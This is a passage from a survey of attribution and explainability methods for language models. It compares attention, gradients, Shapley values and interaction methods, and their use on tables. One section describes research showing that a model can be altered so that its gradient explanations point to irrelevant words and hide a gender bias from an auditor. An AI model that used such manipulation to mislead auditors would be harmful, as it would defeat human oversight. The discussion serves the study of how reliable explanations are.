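The decoder's attention to the source has the right shape for the attribution matrix, but inserting the scores there mostly failed. Replacing the student's scores with Marian-MT's attention weights lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7 for German and from 40.7 to 13.7 for Arabic. The ranking of the methods also changed. For French with multiplication, Integrated Gradients was best, with a gain of 4.7 points, and attention was worst, with a loss of 7.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's output diverges from the reference during generation, while the matrix stays tied to the reference's tokens. If so, the result is weak evidence about the attribution methods, but it does show that their ranking depends on where the scores are inserted.

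The last column of the table comes closer to a test of faithfulness because its matrices explain the teacher's own output. The methods rank in almost the same order there. However, the student still receives scores computed from the text it has to produce, which leaks information about that text. In an earlier study of classifiers, Pruthi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving students the explanations during training but not during testing. A similar rule for translation would remove the leak.

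Another experiment suggests that attributions help the student more when they fit the attention mechanism. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's matrix from the source and the translation. They measured how often its three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token matched those in the original matrix. Across methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU at between 0.88 and 0.97. Attention weights were among the easiest to reproduce, as one would expect, since they came from a transformer. The researchers conclude that the student benefits from attributions it can imitate.

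That seems right, and it weakens the ranking as a measure of faithfulness. If a teacher's real dependencies were complicated, a faithful matrix would be hard to imitate and would score badly. The correlation also rests on only eight methods, so one or two of them could strongly affect it. A useful control would be to test matrices from an ordinary word-alignment tool with no access to the teacher. If these helped as much as the teacher's attention weights, the test would be measuring knowledge of word order and vocabulary.

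### One model, different winners

Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as did Jantsch and colleagues. Their measures differ, but each can be reduced to a single number, where higher is better. For Huang and Chan, the table gives the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve, where the curves show how often the model's answer changes. For Jantsch and colleagues, it gives the probability of the correct answer when only the top tokens are kept minus its probability when those tokens are removed. This difference is in percentage points and is averaged over different numbers of tokens. The last column repeats the translation gains with Marian-MT and human references.

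| Method | Huang and Chan, film reviews | Huang and Chan, yes-or-no questions | Jantsch and colleagues, film reviews | Jantsch and colleagues, short answers | Nourbakhsh and colleagues, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −2.6 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.05 | 11.9 | 60.1 | 24.8 |
| Value zeroing | 0.18 | 0.06 | – | – | 25.0 |
| Saliency | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −3.3 | 10.8 |
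| Input × Gradient | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 29.2 | 10.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.17 | 11.1 | 61.6 | 12.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.20 | – | – | 10.8 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.08 | 0.09 | – | – | – |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | – | – | 30.2 | 74.8 | – |

(The attention weights come from the last layer in both Llama studies and from an average over all layers in the translation study.)

In both Llama studies, attention does much better than saliency and Input × Gradient on film reviews. The order is the same in the translation study. Value zeroing's results are close to attention's wherever both were tested.

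Studies that use questions about a passage have contradictory results. On yes-or-no questions, saliency does four times as well as attention. On short-answer questions, saliency does worse than random scores, and attention does about as well as Integrated Gradients. The tasks may explain the conflict, because a short answer appears in the passage and a head that copies it must attend to it, whereas the passage contains no "true" or "false" to copy. But the studies also differ in what they count as a change, so the conflict may come from the tests instead. Running both tests on both sets of questions would show which explanation is right.

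Layer-wise Target Propagation leads in every column where it appears, mostly because the tokens it selects preserve the answer well. On the removal test alone, attention is slightly better on two of the three datasets that Jantsch and colleagues used. On factual sentences, deleting the top tokens left the correct word with an average probability of 5.3% for last-layer attention and 5.8% for Layer-wise Target Propagation. Neither Llama study included AttnLRP, which had the best results in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues.

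*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* adds little to the ranking. It compares its own score with Input × Gradient, GradientSHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent on six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper reports that its score does better than the others or comes close in most cases, but it uses only seven prompts and gives the results only as charts. The tests also favor its score because they measure nearly the same change in the response's probability as the score does, just as a removal test favors occlusion.

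Each of these papers that proposes a new method reports that it performs best, or close to best, on the measure the paper emphasises. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) does too. Its method ranks tokens by patterns in how a model's hidden vectors change as the model processes a text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news. They then had GPT-4.1 list the most important words in each text and treated the list as the correct answer. Their method recovered a larger share of these words than Integrated Gradients did for every model and dataset. They also ran a second test, which gave a different result.

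Agreement with GPT-4.1 is a test of plausibility, since GPT-4.1 had no access to what the smaller models computed. To test faithfulness, Joshi and colleagues masked each method's top tokens and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Their method came last of three in four of the nine accuracy comparisons, although they write that it consistently came first or second. On hateful posts with Qwen, it recovered more of GPT-4.1's words than Integrated Gradients did (64% against 60%), but masking its top tokens lowered accuracy by only 44%, compared with 57% for Integrated Gradients.

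## What can a single score per token not express?

An attribution method that passed all of these tests would still return one number per token. Tokens often matter only in combination, like the inputs to a logical AND, and separate scores can't show this. For example, a model that reads "The capital of France is" needs both "capital" and "France" to answer *Paris*.

In the film review "It never fails to impress", the phrases "never" and "fails to" cancel each other. Removing only one of them makes the review negative, but removing both leaves it positive. If the target function is the score for "negative", it behaves like exclusive or (XOR), with an output of 1 when exactly one of the phrases is present.

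Let $f(1,0)$ be the output when only the first token is present, and so on. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the tokens, so the first token's scores are

$$\text{occlusion} = f(1,1) - f(0,1), \qquad \text{Shapley} = \tfrac12\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big]$$

For AND, adding "France" first leaves the output unchanged and adding it second raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. For XOR, adding "never" first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. The table gives the scores when both tokens are present.

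| Behaviour | Output with both, one or neither | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| OR (either is enough) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Each token adds 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither token matters | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Shapley value gives the first three behaviours the same scores, and it can't distinguish XOR from a model that ignores both tokens. Occlusion can't distinguish OR from a model that ignores both. Using the two methods together would be enough to tell all these behaviours apart for two tokens, but 20 tokens have over a million subsets, and two lists of 20 scores can't describe how a model behaves on all of them.

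Suppose two retrieved documents led a model to a wrong answer. Deleting one of them fixes the answer if the model needed both, but we have to delete both if either was enough. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs to passages in long prompts, proves that the responsible passages get positive Shapley values in both cases. The scores therefore help us find the documents but don't show how many to delete.

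The interaction between two tokens is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

$$I_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between the two tokens is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 0 for the other two rows. A positive interaction is often called synergy and a negative one redundancy. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can show neither. This is because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the tokens involved, according to a 1963 theorem by Harsanyi. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) builds on this theorem. For OR, each token's score is its separate effect of 1 plus half of the −1 interaction, which gives 0.5.

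*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three inputs, $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three are 1 and the baseline is 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1. But setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by only 1. To address this, the paper gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a single joint score.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a broader result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

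The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the current input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs can vary continuously.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include a rich set of piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do.

Consider any rule that answers such a question from the scores alone. Its sensitivity is how often it correctly answers yes, and its specificity is how often it correctly answers no, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

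$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

Four invented models, each with one feature, show how this can happen. The baseline input is 0, the current input is 1, and every model outputs 0 at the baseline. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the total change in output.

| Output between 0 and 1 | Score | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
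|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 0.5 at 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Increasing a feature with a score of 1 could raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with a score of 0. The plain gradient does measure how the output responds to very small changes in a feature. It is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

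The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients on embeddings, which vary continuously. But people usually want to know what happens if another word replaces "milk", rather than what happens if its embedding moves slightly. For tokens that are either present or absent, the table with AND and XOR illustrates a similar point more directly.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that the scores alone guarantee nothing, but it doesn't show how often they are misleading for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, so the results don't settle that question for text.

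They advise defining the question precisely and then testing it on the model itself. For example, we can find out whether a customer's gender affects an answer by changing the pronoun and running the model again. Two runs are enough for one prompt, and repeating the test on many prompts shows how general the effect is. Broader questions take more runs, and one of their examples needs roughly 20,000 evaluations.

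### Why Transformers don't simply add up their tokens

The infidelity test adds up the scores of the removed tokens to predict the drop in output. This treats the model as additive, with a fixed weight $w$ for each token and a constant $b$:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Transformer without position information can't compute a function that adds up a separate score for each token, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

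The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Suppose "perfect" has a weight of 1.5. An additive model with $b = 0$ outputs 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 when the word appears once, twice and three times. In a Transformer, every copy has the same embedding and therefore the same value vector. The attention weights add up to 1, so each head's weighted average of these identical vectors equals that same vector. All positions also leave the first layer with identical vectors, so the same argument applies to every later layer, and the output is the same however often the word appears.

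Real Transformers have position information, so they could in principle count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, but they do not fully prove this. They therefore trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts in which ten words had fixed weights. The models gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the additive rule well.

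The mismatch also distorts the explanations. The correct score for each copy of "perfect" was 1.5, but SHAP's scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as we would expect from dividing a nearly constant total among more and more copies.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the proof compares texts of different lengths, while many attribution methods replace tokens and keep the length fixed. If a head gives all $n$ positions equal weight, its output is the sum of the value vectors divided by $n$, which is additive for fixed $n$. Additive scores can therefore work for some models and some kinds of masking, but the architecture gives no reason to expect them to work in general.

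### Separating value from importance

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a surrogate that imitates the softmax. It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and models the log-odds of a two-class prediction as a weighted average:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The value is what the token would contribute on its own, and the importance determines how much it counts next to other tokens. Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and $e^s = 1$, while "awful" has a value of −3 and $e^s = 9$. The surrogate then gives these outputs:

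- **"the":** 1
- **"awful":** −3
- **"the awful":** $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -2.6$
- **"awful awful":** −3

An additive model would give −2 for "the awful" and −6 for "awful awful". In a real film review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but very little importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from texts and used each method's scores to predict the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of AttnLRP, the closest competitor. SLALOM had an advantage in this test because the researchers had fitted it to outputs for texts with tokens removed, which AttnLRP doesn't use. In a deletion test, which depends only on the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM was no better than SHAP. With 5,000 samples per text, SLALOM took 3.8 seconds and SHAP took 11.6 seconds. AttnLRP, which needs no samples, took 0.02 seconds.

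The evidence that the two numbers serve different purposes is mixed. The values correlated at 0.64 with word weights from a simple word-counting classifier, while the importances correlated at only about 0.35 on most models. But the two predicted which words people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews almost equally well, with average scores of 0.716 and 0.724 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

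SLALOM can't represent "It never fails to impress" either. If adding "never" alone turns a positive review negative, "never" must have a negative value, and the same goes for "fails to". Adding a second negative value to an average that is already negative can't make it positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses. They also focused on classification, so the results may not carry over to generated text.

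### Gradients that mislead on purpose

Gradient scores can be made deliberately misleading, as well as being incomplete. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can alter a model so that its gradients point to irrelevant words while its predictions hardly change.

A small change to a model's output can greatly change its gradients. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. In one study, researchers combined a BERT classifier with a small network that barely affected the predictions but strongly affected the gradients.

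On sentiment classification, the altered model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but the share of sentences in which a gradient-based score ranked the first word highest rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. In another test, the original model relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies. Altering the model lowered the pronouns' gradient scores from above average to far below average, which could hide the bias from an auditor.

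Integrated Gradients mostly resisted the attack. The positive and negative slopes of the sine function above cancel when added up, so they can change the total by at most 0.002. On sentiment classification, the share of sentences in which the first word ranked highest rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, but it reached 47.8% when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

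LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect them, although other researchers have found separate ways to fool both. Wang and colleagues did not know whether a single model could fool every kind of method, and recommended using several methods that differ as much as possible. Their experiments used classifiers and models that select answers from a passage, not models that generate long texts.

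### What defenders of attribution answer

One defence is that a score measures something specific, and critics often expect it to measure something else. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the baseline, the path or the way of masking. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. For AND, for example, occlusion's 1 is the effect of deleting a token and the Shapley value's 0.5 is the token's share of a joint effect, so the two scores don't contradict each other.

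Even a clearly specified score may reveal little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative. Extra knowledge about the model can help. For instance, if we know how quickly the gradient can change, its value at one point limits what the output can do nearby.

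Another option is to score groups of tokens together. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, we could give $x_1$ a score of 1 and the pair $x_2, x_3$ a joint score of 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a network that makes its predictions from group scores needs at most $m$ groups to get perfect insertion and deletion results on a polynomial with $m$ terms. This result depends on finding the right groups and doesn't cover other kinds of networks.

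### Searching for interactions

For an existing language model, the difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of up to five sentences. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that assumes only a few combinations matter, which lets it handle up to about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

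Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their method works as follows:

1. Mask random sets of words or sentences and record the model's output each time.
2. Fit a collection of decision trees that predicts the output from which inputs were present.
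3. Read the interactions off the trees and keep the strongest ones. In their tests, about 200 terms were enough.

ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15 to 25% better than LASSO, which gives each input a single score, as in ContextCite. The comparison covered four datasets, including two question-answering datasets with Llama models. ProxySPEX was already ahead with few runs, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had levelled off. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more than removing those LASSO selected.

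These tests used up to $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ inputs, which is about 5,300 runs for 100 sentences and almost 28,000 for 400 separate words. ContextCite can produce single scores from 32 runs.

ProxySPEX also works less well when words matter only in combination, as in XOR. If "never" is present in half of the masked texts, adding "fails to" makes the review negative as often as it makes it positive, so the average effect of "fails to" is zero. Decision trees choose one split at a time, so they can easily miss such a pair among hundreds of words.

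*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it fits decision trees, but it computes the interactions from them much faster. The trees' interactions may differ from the model's, so ProxySHAP can also estimate a correction from the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX.

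The correction becomes unreliable for larger combinations. For sets of $k$ of the $n$ inputs, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs, correcting the scores for sets of three would take far more than 10,000 runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, and most prompts are longer than that if every word is an input. Without the correction, the accuracy of the scores depends on the accuracy of the trees.

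Different kinds of interaction can also get the same interaction scores. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) considers the XOR of three inputs, with random values replacing any that are missing. Knowing only two of the inputs reveals nothing about the output. Yet the Shapley interaction index, a standard score for pairs, gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the output. Three separate two-way interactions of that size would get the same pair scores.

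Scoring every possible combination would avoid this, but 20 inputs would need over a million scores. Even the 200 or so terms ProxySPEX keeps are harder to read than a heatmap, as Butler and colleagues concede.

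## What goes wrong when the input is a table, code or a graph?

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, so researchers have to turn a table, graph or molecule into a string first, a step they call linearisation. Program code is already text, but it has a structure that the order of its tokens doesn't show. Attribution methods score tokens, but people usually want to know which cells, edges or lines mattered.

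Here is a small table of sales in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates cells with vertical bars:

```
| Region | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 40 | 55 |
| South | 38 | 47 |
```

Answering "What were sales in the South in 2023?" requires three table cells: the row header "South", the column header "2023" and the cell where they meet, which contains 47.

If each digit, bar, group of dashes and line break is one token, the string has 41 tokens, 22 of them delimiters. Only one token separates 47 from 38, the figure for the wrong year, but 26 tokens separate 47 from "2023". The same table in HTML would need 26 tags, most of them several tokens long.

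Delimiters can merit high scores because they determine which column each value falls in. If we delete "38" and the bar after it, "47" moves into the 2022 column. Occlusion would then raise the score of "38" for keeping "47" in the right column. Replacing "38" with another number avoids this because the layout stays the same.

### From token scores to cells

The next table adds up invented token scores within each cell. The delimiters have the remaining 0.18.

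| | First column | Second column | Third column | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header row | Region: 0.02 | 2022: 0.08 | 2023: 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Second row | North: 0.03 | 40: 0.02 | 55: 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Third row | South: 0.16 | 38: 0.05 | 47: 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Column total | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The cell 47 has the highest total score, 0.23, but it is split between two digits that score 0.12 and 0.11, so the highest-scoring token is "South", with 0.16. The last digit of "2023" has 0.13 of that cell's 0.18, because the other three digits are the same in both years. Averaging the token scores in each cell would lower "2023" to 0.045. Inseq's default rule keeps the largest score in a span, so it would rank "South" first, "2023" second and 47 third.

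The row and column totals are correctly highest for the South and 2023, but this can happen for the wrong reason. If a model ignored the headers and always copied the last number in the table, 47 would get nearly the whole score, and the same row and column would still have the highest totals. Only the cell scores would show that the model hadn't used the headers. Even the cell scores can't show that the two headers are useful only in combination, which is the interaction problem again.

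Foils work well for tables because every cell has natural alternatives. Comparing "4" with the foil "3", the start of 38, tests why the model chose that year, so "2023" should get a high score. Comparing "4" with "5", the start of 55, tests why the model chose that region, so "South" should get a high score.

### Six heatmaps from TableEval

In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs*, Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025) applied Inseq to real tables. Their benchmark, TableEval, has 3,017 tables from research papers, Wikipedia and financial reports, each as an image and in four text formats. The choice of text format changed the models' results by about 4% at most. Scores varied more by subject, and were up to 34% higher on non-scientific tables than on scientific ones.

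They then used Input × Gradient to explain six outputs (four answers to questions and two statements about a table). They compared Mistral-Nemo, the best of the open text models, with a small Llama 3 model, the worst, and averaged the scores to get one number per input token.

The main example is a financial table formatted as a Python dictionary. The question is about the "Routing" row, and the correct answer is a decrease of $94.1. Mistral-Nemo answered correctly, while Llama 3 gave a number beginning with 42 and assigned that token a low probability. In both heatmaps, only a few tokens had noticeable scores. For Mistral-Nemo, these were largely in the relevant year columns. For Llama 3, they were largely on "Routing" and at the start and end of the prompt. The other examples also had high scores at the start and end.

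Borisova and colleagues say the scores are sparse because of saturation and perhaps the length of the prompt. The scores at the two ends of the prompt may have little to do with the table. The first token is often an attention sink. The last tokens come just before the answer, and Input × Gradient seemed to favour nearby words in Yin and Neubig's tests.

The two models also split numbers differently. Mistral-Nemo makes each digit a separate token, while Llama 3 often groups three digits into one, so "2023" becomes "202" and "3". Borisova and colleagues suspect that this makes it harder for Llama 3 to tell neighbouring years apart. Their explanation is plausible, and renaming the years "A" and "B" in both the table and the question would be an easy way to test it. If Llama 3 still gave the wrong answer, the way it splits numbers would not be the cause.

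Six cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample and all showed the same pattern, that pattern could still be absent from up to 39% of cases (at 95% confidence). The sample wasn't random, because the researchers picked it from datasets with short outputs or high scores. Mistral-Nemo also has four times as many parameters as the Llama model and different training data, so the heatmaps can't show why one model succeeded and the other failed.

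The method is another reason for caution. Borisova and colleagues chose Input × Gradient partly because they consider it more faithful than attention weights, but in the Llama tests described in an earlier section, the better method depended on the task. Contrasting "42" with the correct "94" would explain Llama 3's mistake more directly than averaging over the whole answer.

### Attention in 2,000 table questions

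A much larger study appeared in March 2026. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, analysed 16 models on 2,000 examples, 500 from each of four datasets. The average prompt had between 651 and 1,012 tokens, depending on the dataset. They divided each prompt into the system prompt, the table and the question, and measured how much attention each part received. They also measured each part's contribution in a layer as the length of everything its tokens add through attention:

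$$C(S) = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in S} \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\rVert$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens in that part of the prompt, $h$ runs over the heads, and $i$ is the position generating the next token. This applies the norm-based correction of Kobayashi and colleagues to a whole part of the prompt instead of a single token.

The system prompt received more attention than the table or the question in all but the middle layers, but it contributed little in any layer, as we would expect of an attention sink. The table received only modest attention, but its contribution grew in the later layers. The difference in length skews this comparison somewhat, because the table has hundreds of tokens whose vectors add up, while the system prompt can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant."

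Attention within the table was spread over the whole table in the first layers, narrowed to a few cells in the middle layers, and then spread out again. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", attention in the middle layers was concentrated on the answer cell, "China", and the column header "Gold".

Wang and colleagues measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is $\ln n$ when attention is even across $n$ tokens. Entropy was clearly higher for HTML tables than for Markdown tables. They suggest that the extra tags scatter the model's attention, but some of the increase comes simply from HTML using more tokens. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of 3.7 over 40 tokens and 4.8 over 120, even if the table is the same. Summing the attention within each cell first would make the two formats comparable. Accuracy mostly differed by no more than one or two points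 between the formats.

All these measures are averages over the generated tokens. For three of the four datasets, the prompt asked for the answer in JSON, which adds brackets and quotation marks. When Qwen2.5 7B answered "China", most of what it generated was formatting. The averages therefore describe how the models wrote the formatting as well as how they found the answer.

### What happened when the table was hidden

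To test whether the attention mattered, Wang and colleagues set all attention weights on the table to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Hiding the table in the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. The effect of hiding it in the last quarter varied widely between models. TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables, lost only 6.5 points, compared with 58.8 and 56.3 for the first two quarters. The Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter the table was hidden in.

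In Llama 3.1 8B, the table's contribution was largest near the final layers, yet hiding the table there did little harm to the Llama models. The length of a contribution vector is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of removing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the late layers amplify information that earlier layers have extracted.

The early results also have more than one explanation. Masking all attention to the table blocks the question's access to it, and presumably also prevents cells from collecting information from their headers. Either effect could cause the damage.

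Wang and colleagues also checked whether the 20 table cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15 included the model's answer. On 200 questions that only required looking up a cell, the answer was among them in 53.0% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Without the sizes of the tables, it is hard to say how good 53.0% is. The medal table in their example has 48 cells, including headers, so 20 random cells would contain the answer 42% of the time. In a table of several hundred cells, they would contain it much less often.

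When the 20 cells included the correct one, Llama answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen 71.2%. Among wrong answers, attention missed the correct cell in 52.8% of cases for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest using such misses to detect errors. To judge that idea, we would also need to know how often attention missed the correct cell when the answer was right.

When models reasoned before answering, the overall share of attention on the table rose, but the share from the final answer tokens alone fell slightly in the middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues think the reasoning text already contains what the model needs from the table. If so, an explanation of the answer alone would point to the reasoning and miss the cells behind it, as with "twelve" and "dozen" in the earlier example.

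### An earlier link between attention and errors

Two years earlier, *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (Bhandari, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compared attention before and after rearranging a table. The researchers swapped rows, swapped columns or transposed the table, none of which changes the correct answer. For Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia tables, rearrangements that changed the entropy of attention more also tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, which agrees with the later study.

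The 0.90 correlation is based on only five kinds of rearrangement, so it means the two rankings were identical except for one neighbouring pair. Bhandari and colleagues report p = 0.037, which matches the usual approximation, but counting all 120 possible orders gives 0.083, so the result could easily be chance. They also found a positive correlation for nearly all of 18 combinations of model and dataset, which is better evidence.

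Their search for individual sensitive heads is less convincing. Even if none of the model's 1,024 heads were related to accuracy, we would expect about 43 to reach a correlation of 0.90 or more by chance.

### Did the method fail, or the model?

When a heatmap for a table looks strange, the attribution method may have missed the cells the model used, or the heatmap may be right and the model may have misread the table. The heatmap alone doesn't show which happened, so the test is to change the table and check the model's answer. The next table shows how two imaginary models would answer the question about sales in the South in 2023.

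| Change to the table | A model that looks up the answer | A model that copies the last number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 |
| Replace 47 with 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Swap the year columns, headers included | 47 | 38 |
| Swap only the two year headers | 38 | 47 |

The first change shows that both models use the cell, so an attribution score near zero for 47 would be a mistake. The other two changes show that only one model uses the headers. For the model that copies the last number, a heatmap with no score on the headers would be faithful, even though it looks wrong.

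For 141 questions, Bhandari and colleagues replaced the answer in the table with a false one of the same type, such as "Beijing" for "Bangkok, Thailand", and counted a response as correct if it matched the new table. Large models got 21% right, compared with 36% on the original tables, though the original set had 204 questions. With no table, they still got 6% right. The models must have known or guessed those answers, so the table's cells may deserve little credit for them even when the table is present.

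Models are also bad at naming the cells that support an answer. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave four models with about 4 billion parameters a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked for the supporting cells. With tables in Markdown, the models named the right cells 26% of the time on average, but answered 55% of the questions correctly when asked for the answer instead. They found the right row 72% of the time and the right column 30% of the time.

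The models identified the right cells 34% of the time when the tables were images, but less than 1% of the time when they were JSON. The models answered questions as well with JSON as with Markdown, so they could read the tables. Since every model scored so low with JSON, the cell labels may not have been usable in that format.

This is a limit of the models, not of attribution methods. Alqurnawi and colleagues asked the models for a citation in words, and that citation may not match what happened inside the model. A gradient method might still identify the cell that a model used but failed to name.

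### Scoring cells instead of tokens

Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEBACK*, built a system that works with cells from the start. It uses a language model for each of these steps:

1. Select the columns needed for the answer.
2. Write a filter, similar to a database query, that keeps only the relevant rows.
3. Split the question into smaller ones.
4. Find the cells that answer each smaller question.
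5. Match those cells to the phrases of the answer.

Splitting the question identifies relevant cells that the answer doesn't mention. If the answer is that an event lasted 50 seconds, the evidence is its start and end times, and neither cell contains "50".

Anvekar and colleagues labelled the supporting cells for about 1,500 questions from three datasets. They compared TraceBack with Inseq, whose scores they summed or otherwise combined for each cell. Precision is the percentage of cells selected by a method that people had also labelled, and recall is the percentage of labelled cells that the method selected.

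| Dataset | Inseq, precision | Inseq, recall | TraceBack, precision | TraceBack, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| FetaQA (Wikipedia) | 56.5 | 44.2 | 89.8 | 78.8 |
| AITQA (airline reports) | 19.2 | 97.1 | 52.4 | 95.2 |

On AITQA, the Inseq version found nearly all the marked cells, but it must have selected roughly five times too many. A stricter cutoff would have raised its precision and lowered its recall, so the result depends on the cutoff as well as the scores.

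More importantly, TraceBack and Inseq measure different things. TraceBack takes the question, the table and the finished answer, and looks for cells that support the answer. It would select the same cells if the model had answered from memory. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and it is what the human labels test, whereas Inseq's scores are meant to show what a model relied on. The comparison also used GPT-4o for TraceBack but a version of Qwen3 for Inseq.

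TraceBack is more useful for checking a figure in a financial report, but it offers little help in explaining why a model got the figure wrong. A reasonable compromise is to apply a faithful method to whole cells, for example by replacing the content of one cell at a time and leaving the delimiters unchanged. The sales table would need only nine such runs, one per cell.

A classifier can also take a table as input without linearising it. Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, fed a transformer groups of columns, such as all 40 soil types in a forest dataset. Each group is one input, so there are no delimiters, and the model has no position information because the order of columns means nothing.

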